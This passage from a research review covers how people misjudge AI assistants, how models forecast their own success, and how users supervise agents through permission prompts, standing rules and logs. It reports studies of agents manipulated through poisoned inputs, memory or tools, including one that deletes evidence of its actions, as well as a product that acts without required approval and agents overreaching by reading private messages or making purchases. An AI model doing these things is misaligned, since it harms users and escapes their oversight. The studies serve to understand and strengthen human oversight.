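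In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) brought this kind of test closer to everyday use. They gave 45 people passages of spoken French with an English machine translation of each sentence. Participants could accept a sentence or replace it with a professional translation. A separate language model then used the finished passage to answer a multiple-choice question. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence replaced. Participants lost six points if they left in an error that made the model answer wrongly. They therefore had to judge whether each translation, even if imperfect, was good enough for the model to answer correctly.

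Of the 16 passages, 11 contained an error that would lead to a wrong answer. Some participants also saw a transcript of the French or highlights on suspected errors. The last two rows of the table, calculated from the scoring rules, show how someone who knew nothing about the system would score.

| Help or strategy | Average score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 46.9 | 64.6% |
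| Transcript of the French | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Suspected errors highlighted | 38.5 | 70.0% |
| Accept every translation | −6 | 31% |
| Replace every translation | 0 | 100% |

Participants knew something about where the system failed. The highlights led to more correct answers but lower scores, because people often replaced whatever was highlighted, including harmless sentences. The transcript's three-point advantage is weak evidence because each group had only 15 people. Among fluent French speakers, those with the transcript scored lower than those without it (54.2 against 71.0), perhaps because they listened less carefully, but each of these groups had only five people.

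People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, but those with basic French didn't, and tended to replace more and more sentences to avoid the penalty. Participants quickly learned to spot translations that sounded unnatural or incomplete. The system did worse on sport than on science, and participants knew every passage would be about one or the other, but they found topic the hardest clue to use. Users of a real translation app would probably learn more slowly, since they would see fewer serious errors and might never find out they had missed one.

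### Expecting more of an AI than of a person

People also have expectations before they see a system do anything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". A third of them never learned the real scores, and this group expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average and another person by 0.8.

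Everyone else saw the real scores after each set. The researchers had chosen language models that performed about as well as the human players, so accurate estimates would have been no higher for the AI than for the humans. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points above an equally good human player.

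To examine these estimates, the researchers used an item response model, which in its basic form is:

x = f(a − d)

where x is a player's score on a set, a is the player's ability and d is the difficulty of the set. The function f turns the difference between a and d into a score from 0 to 12, with some random variation. Nobody can observe a or d directly, but both can be estimated from the scores of many players on many sets. A player who does well on sets that most people find hard probably has a high a, and a set on which even strong players do badly probably has a high d.

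Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to people's estimates. Here x is the score a participant expects the AI to get, a is the ability the participant believes the AI has, and d is how hard the participant thinks the set is for it. They fitted one version with a single perceived ability and another with a separate perceived ability for each topic, then used both to predict each participant's last four estimates. The version with separate abilities gave a probability of about 18% to the estimate a participant actually made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random choice among the 13 possible scores. Participants therefore noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, though the difference between the versions is modest.

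Participants still thought the AI's abilities were more closely connected than a person's, when the real connections were similar. After the first round with a weaker AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. A user who thinks this way might stop trusting an assistant's translations because it made a mistake in a sum.

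Participants also relied less on their own experience when judging the AI. If they thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected another person to do badly too, but their estimate for the AI stayed much the same. This may be sensible, since questions that are hard for people can be easy for a language model, but it leaves users with less information for predicting where an assistant will fail.

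### Generalising from one answer to another

Nobody can try an assistant on every task, so people use the answers they have seen to predict how it will do on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. The function takes a question that someone has seen a model answer, along with whether the answer was correct, and gives the person's belief that the model will answer a different question correctly.

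To measure how people generalise about a language model's abilities, researchers asked them how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw its response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgments in total. With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change it. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could identify the pair that did about 81% of the time, which means that people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

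According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise their belief after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). If a model gets an easy question about colour wrong, people are likely to expect less of it on a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer makes little difference. Language models can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, so this reasoning suits a student better than a model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) in which people made the same mistake of applying human ideas of difficulty to a language model.

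Vafa and colleagues found several cases in which Llama-2, a language model from Meta, answered one question correctly and then failed another that people expected it to get right. It correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team, but got a nearly identical problem wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but when given two short descriptions, one of a stabbing, it failed to pick out the clearly wrong act.

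Misplaced expectations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user correctly concludes that A can do only arithmetic and gives it ten arithmetic questions, but assumes that B is good at all maths and gives it ten questions of each of the three kinds. A gets all ten right, while B gets 20 right and ten wrong. If each wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with A.

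To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared people's beliefs with each model's answers. For each question, the score is:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the belief that it will answer correctly. Belief in a right answer earns points, and so does doubt about a wrong one. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers, which suits a user who would rely on the model only when very sure of it. For example, an α of 9 corresponds to a user who needs to be 90% sure, and an α of 99 to one who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers then averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

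| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when users needed to be 50% or 90% sure and worst when they needed to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

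The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. The score in the last column depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong. The figures imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 63% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%, which is a small difference for a sample of 500 pairs of questions per model. People with such beliefs would be far from 99% sure, so very cautious users would rarely rely on either model. The beliefs are BERT's estimates, based on a survey that didn't tell people which model they were judging. The table does show that people would be too confident about the wrong answers of every model in it.

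*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a more direct test by Carlini (2024), in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Users can also wait for the answer and then decide whether to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this by showing 301 participants questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asking them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Few participants had the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, so they had to rely mostly on what the model had written.

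The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave its chosen option. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The table shows how often each kind of confidence was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

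| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 78% | 59% |

The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the people reading the explanations. Participants' confidence was also less well calibrated than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they expected too many correct answers. The researchers had chosen questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to better performance would have overestimated the models' accuracy on these questions, but that doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

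In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Some gave no reasons, some gave short ones, and some gave long ones, which had a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Participants trusted an answer less when the statement was less confident, and more when the explanation was longer. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate in the comparison was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be chance.

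The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and they were better at spotting wrong answers, but they were no more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful only if the user can act on it, for example by checking a reliable source.

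### Predicting how much time an assistant saves

People also have to predict whether using an assistant is worth the trouble. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 participants, using GPT-4o as the assistant. The 24 tasks, an easier and a harder version of each of 12 types, were simple enough to finish in under five minutes without help. They included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message.

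In the second study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another group did the tasks, with each person randomly assigned to use AI or work alone.

| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People were good at predicting how long they would take on their own but expected AI to be about twice as fast as it was. They seem to have forgotten the work of using it. Participants spent an average of 48.7 seconds writing prompts, longer than they had predicted for the whole task. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone, so it must have saved time on the harder ones.

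People also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, but for a different reason. They correctly predicted how much effort the tasks would take with AI but overestimated how much the tasks would take without it.

In the first study, participants could choose whether to use AI, and they used it for 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would "prefer" to do each task, had chosen AI for only 33%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. But asking people what they would prefer isn't quite the same as asking what they would do. The participants who did the tasks also had a chat window right below the answer box, which may have tempted them to use it.

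The third study tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for participants who had first worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. By contrast, participants in the Marvin game and most of those in the translation study improved with practice. One explanation is that those participants saw the result of each decision, whereas someone who uses AI to add two numbers doesn't see how long the sum would have taken without it.

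These studies measured time and effort, but people may also use AI to avoid mistakes. The comparison excluded wrong or poor answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using AI. Someone who spends ten extra seconds to halve the risk of a mistake may be making a reasonable choice.

Yu and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI assistance slowed professional software developers by 19%. In both studies people expected a benefit that didn't appear, although the tasks were very different. The time needed to write a prompt can easily cancel out the time saved on a one-minute task, but it is less likely to explain a slowdown in professional programming. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since the METR trial, so the 19% is no guide to what developers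 should expect now. People who do similar work with newer tools may be right to believe that AI saves them time.

### Expecting too little

These experiments also show signs that people underestimate assistants, though most of them focused on overconfidence. When Marvin's errors were less regular, many participants rejected its advice even when it was right. This was often sensible, because accepting wrong advice cost four times as much as accepting right advice earned. People with basic French also replaced more translations than they needed to. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who overruled the model on a multiple-choice question had good reason to doubt its answers, which were right only 39% of the time, but their own answers were right only 33% of the time.

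People who judge an assistant as they would a student will underestimate it whenever it fails at something easy but can do something hard. A user who sees an assistant miscount the letters in a word may not bother to ask it for help with a legal document. This mistake is hard to correct through experience because the user never sees the work the assistant would have done, whereas someone who expects too much has a chance of noticing the errors.

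Users' beliefs can also become too pessimistic as assistants improve. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the people who expected an AI to beat them by three questions out of 12 were too optimistic about the January 2023 models the researchers had chosen. The same expectation could easily be too low for a current assistant. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that people may generalise differently as they learn more about language models, and recommend collecting new data over time.

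Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an update made an AI more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases where users had learned to trust it. Teams of people and AI could do worse after the update than before. Suppose Nadia's calendar assistant used to get time zones wrong but always invited the right people, and an update reverses this. She may keep checking every time zone because she underestimates the assistant's ability to handle them, and miss an invitation to the wrong client because she still trusts it to choose the right people.

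### Why asking the assistant isn't enough

An obvious way to predict whether an assistant can do a task is to ask it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this with 1,140 short programming tasks. Before attempting each task, a model estimated the probability that it would succeed. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, but newer and larger models weren't generally better at this. Anthropic's models were an exception, as newer Claude models were both less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart.

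The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It gained $1 if it accepted a task and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. Since the model could do about half the tasks, accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no money. After nine offers, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

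Barkan and colleagues tested whether models predict their own success better once they have started work. They gave ten models a set of 500 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success each time a model used a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. By the end, just four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure than they had been at the start. A user who asks an agent halfway through a job whether it is going well may therefore get a more misleading answer than at the beginning.

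The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may predict their own success more accurately. For the short tasks and the job offers, the researchers turned off the models' ability to reason before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. All the tasks involved programming, so the results don't show how accurately an assistant can report which files it can open or what it remembers.

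An assistant's estimates can still help users rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed. If an assistant says that it is 95% sure of one task and 70% sure of another, both figures may be too high, but the second task is probably the one to check. Barkan and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models predicted their success on trivia and other questions about as well as people predicted their own, or better. But the user may be overconfident about the assistant too, and then asking it for an estimate is likely to confirm the user's mistake.

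Another option is to have a separate program, called an assessor, predict when a model will fail. PredictaBoard, a test by Pacchiardi and colleagues, evaluates a language model and an assessor together. Before the model answers each question, the assessor estimates the chance that it will succeed. Questions with a low chance can then go to a person or another system. The test measures what share of questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

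A less accurate model can score higher on this measure if its failures are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other makes fewer mistakes overall but at random. They consider the first car safer because its driver knows when to take over. Unlike the participants who read the models' explanations, an assessor never sees the model's answer, so a long and convincing explanation can't affect its prediction.

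## Experiments in which users supervise an agent

People who supervise an agent have four main safeguards, and each requires them to know something different about it.

| Safeguard | What the user does | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Approves or refuses an action before the agent takes it | What the action will do, and whether the task needs it |
| Standing rule | Decides in advance to allow a kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask | Which future actions the rule will cover |
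| Activity log | Reads a record of what the agent did | Which entries look wrong, and what the log leaves out |
| Final review | Checks the finished work | How the agent tends to fail, and what it may have done that the result doesn't show |

### Settings that don't do what they say

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They gave each agent a few permissions, assigned it tasks under every available setting, and then withdrew the permissions to see whether it lost access.

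The products tended towards one of two extremes. Some sent users frequent permission prompts, which people tend to approve too readily when there are many. Others let an AI model decide, and users had little say in what it approved and little information about it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at least made this automatic review a visible setting that was off by default.

Some labels were misleading. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking even when the setting was "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who trusted the label was wrong about what the agent could do without asking and had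 no practical way to find out.

Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, had a similar problem. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw the permission within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions still had it when reopened. ChatGPT was inconsistent between modes. Its chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, while its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. A user who had learned how one mode behaved would have been wrong to expect the same from the other.

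Twelve of the 21 proposed systems reduce the work of setting permissions. Five of those ask the user for nothing and infer the rules from the request and its context. This gives users fewer chances to choose badly but makes it harder for them to know what the rules are. Only six of the 21 clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later.

### What European law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act makes two kinds of organisation responsible for the knowledge that human oversight depends on: providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that both must take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that, under amendments that took effect on 27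 July 2026, they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limitations, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendments kept the oversight duties for the eight categories of high-risk use listed in Annex III, but postponed the compliance deadline to 2 December 2027.

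Neither article helps Nadia much at home. The Act does not treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, and an email and calendar assistant would not normally count as high-risk. If she used it at work, her employer would have to support her AI literacy, but she probably wouldn't learn from a general course on AI that moving a meeting emails every guest.

### Noticing a manipulated agent

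An attacker can mislead people through an agent they already trust. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people notice this, using HAT-Lab, a platform on which people work with agents that the researchers have secretly manipulated. HAT-Lab has nine scenarios, including choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and comparing ways to travel. In five of them the researchers tampered with material the agent read, in three with what it remembered or carried over from earlier work, and in one with a tool it used. The agent might then recommend the wrong candidate, pass on private information or quote an inflated price.

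Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users with a degree, and gave each person three scenarios. A questionnaire on each scenario asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, a participant also had to describe correctly what had gone wrong.

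Beforehand, 75.3% of participants said they were confident of spotting problems with AI. Among those who saw only a disclaimer at the start, the rate of perceiving an attack was 8.6% and the rate of identifying it was 2.7%. The paper lists the size of this group as 101 in its description of the design and 183 in its results. Across all 303 participants, including those who received stronger warnings, the rate of perceiving an attack was 14.1%. These percentages probably refer to attacks rather than people, because 85 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one scenario.

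Confident participants were no better at noticing attacks. In what appears to be the disclaimer group, people who rated themselves very or extremely confident perceived 8.0% of attacks, and the rest perceived 8.9%. Those who found the agent's work inconsistent with their expectations perceived 24.3%, compared with 6.9% for those who found it consistent. The paper treats this as evidence that a questioning attitude protects people. But participants rated consistency after the task, so they could easily have given low ratings because they had noticed something odd.

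Missing an attack doesn't prove that someone had a false belief about the agent. In one scenario, the manipulated agent deleted the evidence of its actions, so the mailbox would have looked normal at the end even to a well-informed user. Some participants seem to have known that they should check but stopped too early. One student checked the first few results and trusted the rest because those were right. An IT professional missed the warnings because they were "more focused on solving problems".

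Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants gave the attack on the medical agent the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, the severity question told them what the attack had been, so the rating shows how serious they thought it was once they knew about it and is little evidence of how risky the task seemed while they were doing it.

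The same question may have affected later scenarios. If participants filled in each questionnaire straight after its task, as the wording suggests, they began their second and third tasks knowing that someone had tampered with the first agent. It would then be hard to argue that they missed most attacks because they had never heard that an agent can be manipulated. Comparing first tasks with later ones would help to test this, but the paper does not do so.

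#### Experts and warnings

The study compared three kinds of warning. One group saw a disclaimer at the start, another saw a reminder beside every answer, and a third got an alert that interrupted them when an answer was suspicious. The table gives the share of attacks that people noticed. "Experts" are people with advanced IT or coding skills.

| Warning | Everyone | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
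| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Experts did slightly worse under every warning. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but take for granted the process that produced it. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues also steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the programming and medical scenarios, so experts may have faced attacks that were harder to notice. In the two programming scenarios, experts perceived 0% and 9.1% of attacks, while others perceived 8.1% and 13.5%. Technical knowledge didn't protect people in this study, but the evidence that it made them more vulnerable is weak.

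Interrupting people helped most when the answer was easy to check. With the alert instead of the disclaimer, perception rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel prices and from 9.3% to 15% for email. If the 60 people in the alert group were spread evenly over the scenarios, each percentage for the alert rests on about 20 people, so the sizes of the increases are imprecise. Ease of checking is still a plausible explanation, since anyone can reread a letter, but checking a price means looking it up somewhere else.

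Because every scenario contained an attack, the study could not measure false alarms. Some people may have said they noticed something only because a warning had made them suspicious. Correct identification also seems to have risen, from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But the alert in the study appeared when an answer was suspicious. A real product would have to detect suspicious answers, and it would miss some attacks and interrupt people over harmless answers.

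Many of the people who missed the attack despite seeing reminders or alerts said they trusted AI systems more afterwards, and some took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them. In the alert group, people who missed the attack also found the experience more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). Warnings can evidently lead people to believe, wrongly, that anything without an alert must be safe.

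#### The "over 90%" who became more cautious

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people learn from a harmless attack. They report that over 90% of certain users became more cautious, but describe these users in incompatible ways, as "deceived users" in the introduction and as users who perceived risks in the abstract. The detailed results agree with the abstract, giving the figure for people in the reminder and alert groups who perceived an attack. The figure therefore leaves out people who missed every attack, who presumably need the training most.

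The figure also measures only intention. Participants answered "yes" when asked at the end of the study, just after seeing several attacks, whether they would be more cautious in future. The researchers did not test them again later, so nobody knows whether they became better at noticing a manipulated agent.

### Rules that hand the decision back

Standing rules are meant to reduce interruptions without a loss of control. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The simulation used no real money or accounts.

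Each participant used one of three systems:

- **Case-by-case approval** (34 people): the participant allowed or refused every action.
- **Automatic review** (44 people): an AI model had decided in advance which actions could go ahead and which needed the participant's approval. It referred ten actions to the participant, including all seven that were overreach.
- **Standing rules** (35 people): the participant set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The options were to let the agent do it automatically, have it ask first, or never allow it. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

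People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Their agents carried out 60.4% of the overreach actions, compared with 40.3% under case-by-case approval and 46.1% under automatic review. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. Without them, the gap with case-by-case approval was 25.0 points, so the extra recruits don't explain the result.

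The rules blocked so little because most of them only required the agent to ask for permission. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions that the group faced, 199 triggered permission prompts under the "ask" rules, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 went ahead automatically, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the agent carried out.

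Choosing "ask" for spending or deleting makes sense, because the agent needed to do some of each. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Of the 35 participants, 23 chose "ask" for private information, ten chose "never" and two let the agent go ahead. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since participants couldn't know when they set the rule that no legitimate request would come up, but it protected them only if they then refused the agent's requests.

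The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared. In the standing-rules group, prompts appeared only for people who had chosen "ask".

| Overreach action | Case by case | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
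| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Some of the difference comes from who received the prompts. People who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and would not see it again, so those who were still asked were more willing to approve it. But this can't explain the overall result, because the 60.4% figure covers every overreach action the group faced, including those that a "never" rule blocked, and is still about 20 percentage points higher than under case-by-case approval.

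The results for automatic review are discouraging for a different reason. The model flagged every overreach action and left the final decision to the user, but users approved 46.1% of these actions.

A "never" rule may also cover less than the user who wrote it thinks. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to a category by hand. A real product needs software to do this, and Yan's prototype used a language model that read each tool's description. In tests with "never" rules, the prototype failed to block 14% of the tools it should have. A user who had forbidden an agent to delete anything could therefore still be wrong about its autonomy.

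### What people think an agent needs

Yan's experiment did not record whether participants thought each action was necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about something very similar in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They had 205 people in the United States train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service or a bank. In five of the 20 permission questions, the researchers added data that the tool did not need. Participants could share or refuse each item, either just this once or always. Every question carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

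Sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. Almost all participants (97.0%) shared unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the right decision about every item. Participants were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld their social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task required it. With vaguer items such as a "workspace name", they shared too much 88.9% of the time.

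Participants also selected the data that they thought a task needed, so Wu and colleagues could compare belief, truth and decision.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared | Shared permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 41.8% |
| Yes | No | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| No | Yes | 78.4% | 30.2% |
| No | No | 37.6% | 16.6% |

The last two rows come close to directly testing whether wrong beliefs weaken a safeguard. When the data was unnecessary, people who wrongly thought the task needed it shared it about twice as often as people who knew it didn't, a difference of 41 points. This fits the idea that people refuse unnecessary requests mainly when they recognise them as unnecessary.

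This doesn't prove that people share information because they believe a task needs it, since the researchers did not assign those beliefs. People may more easily assume that a task needs information when it is harmless, and they would readily share harmless information anyway. It would be more convincing to compare, for the same item, people who thought it was necessary with people who didn't. The paper's answer key is also debatable, because the researchers decided what each tool needed when they designed the scenarios.

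The last row shows that correct beliefs often didn't prevent oversharing either. People shared 37.6% of the items they had correctly judged unnecessary, and shared 16.6% permanently. They may not have minded sharing, or may have trusted the assistant's request over their own judgment. The paper doesn't give the number of decisions in each row, so readers can't tell how much of the oversharing involved a false belief.

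Wu and colleagues propose to spare users most of these decisions by predicting them. Their system learns from a person's earlier choices and from people with similar preferences, and it matched users' permanent decisions 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of the decisions. The system also wrongly approved 15.2% of the requests that users had permanently refused. A more basic problem is that the system counts as accurate when it does what the user would have done. If someone shares unnecessary data because they misunderstand the task, a perfect prediction will repeat the mistake without giving them another chance to notice it.

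### Why people approve overreach

A user who approves an agent's overreach may have a wrong mental model, but may also have been inattentive, worn out by prompts, or happy for the agent to go ahead. These explanations call for different remedies, and Yan's data can partly separate them.

Some participants may have approved overreach actions because they wrongly believed the actions were part of the task. Few can have misunderstood the actions themselves, because the prompts described each one in plain language, with the amount or recipient where relevant. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked participants about similar actions in questions that stated that the user had not requested them, but the prompts did not include this reminder. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach actions that came back as prompts matched one that the participant had earlier said the assistant should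 never take, and participants approved 24 of those 56. Some may have changed their minds, and others may not have realised that this was the kind of action they had objected to.

The scope of the task was also open to interpretation. The instructions said that the agent would get the user to the airport and "wrap up your trip plans", which could include a call to confirm the flight. Nearly everyone approved the call, which looks more like a reasonable reading of the instructions than a failure of oversight. Excluding the call lowers the approval rates to 32% for case-by-case approval, 40% for automatic review and 61% for standing rules, but the groups still differ.

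After the simulated day, participants rated how clearly they had understood what each decision allowed or denied. The ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. This gives no sign that standing rules confused people, but self-ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

**Inattention.** Under case-by-case approval, participants allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach, so they were not approving everything blindly. Treated as a single person, the group would have a *d′* of about 1.8, meaning it could tell necessary actions from overreach fairly well, and a *c* of about −0.7, meaning it leaned towards approval.

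Decision times support the same conclusion. People spent an average of 7.9 seconds on each decision under case-by-case approval, 9.0 seconds on each prompt under standing rules and 12.0 seconds under automatic review. Groups took longer when more of their prompts were overreach, perhaps because people stopped to think about the doubtful ones. The standing-rules group approved the most overreach even though it spent longer on each prompt than the case-by-case group, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the difference between those two groups, though it may explain some individual approvals.

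HAT-Lab provides better evidence of inattention, because some participants did not see the warnings. Only 24% of the people who got the initial disclaimer confirmed that they had noticed it. Those who missed the warnings may have known that an agent can go wrong but not have been thinking about it while they worked.

**Fatigue.** The case-by-case group approved less overreach than the standing-rules group, even though it had 18 prompts per person and the standing-rules group had about 11. This is the opposite of what we would expect if prompts had worn people down. Approval did not obviously rise during the day either. Under case-by-case approval, people allowed each of the three afternoon overreach actions about 35% of the time, and each of the evening ones between 21% and 35% of the time. Ratings of how much the process felt like hard work did not differ reliably between the groups.

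This rules out fatigue only as an explanation for the results of a study that took about 11 minutes. Practitioners who use agents every day describe becoming less careful as similar requests pile up, and a single session can't reproduce that. Standing rules might do better over several weeks, when having fewer prompts would have had time to make a difference.

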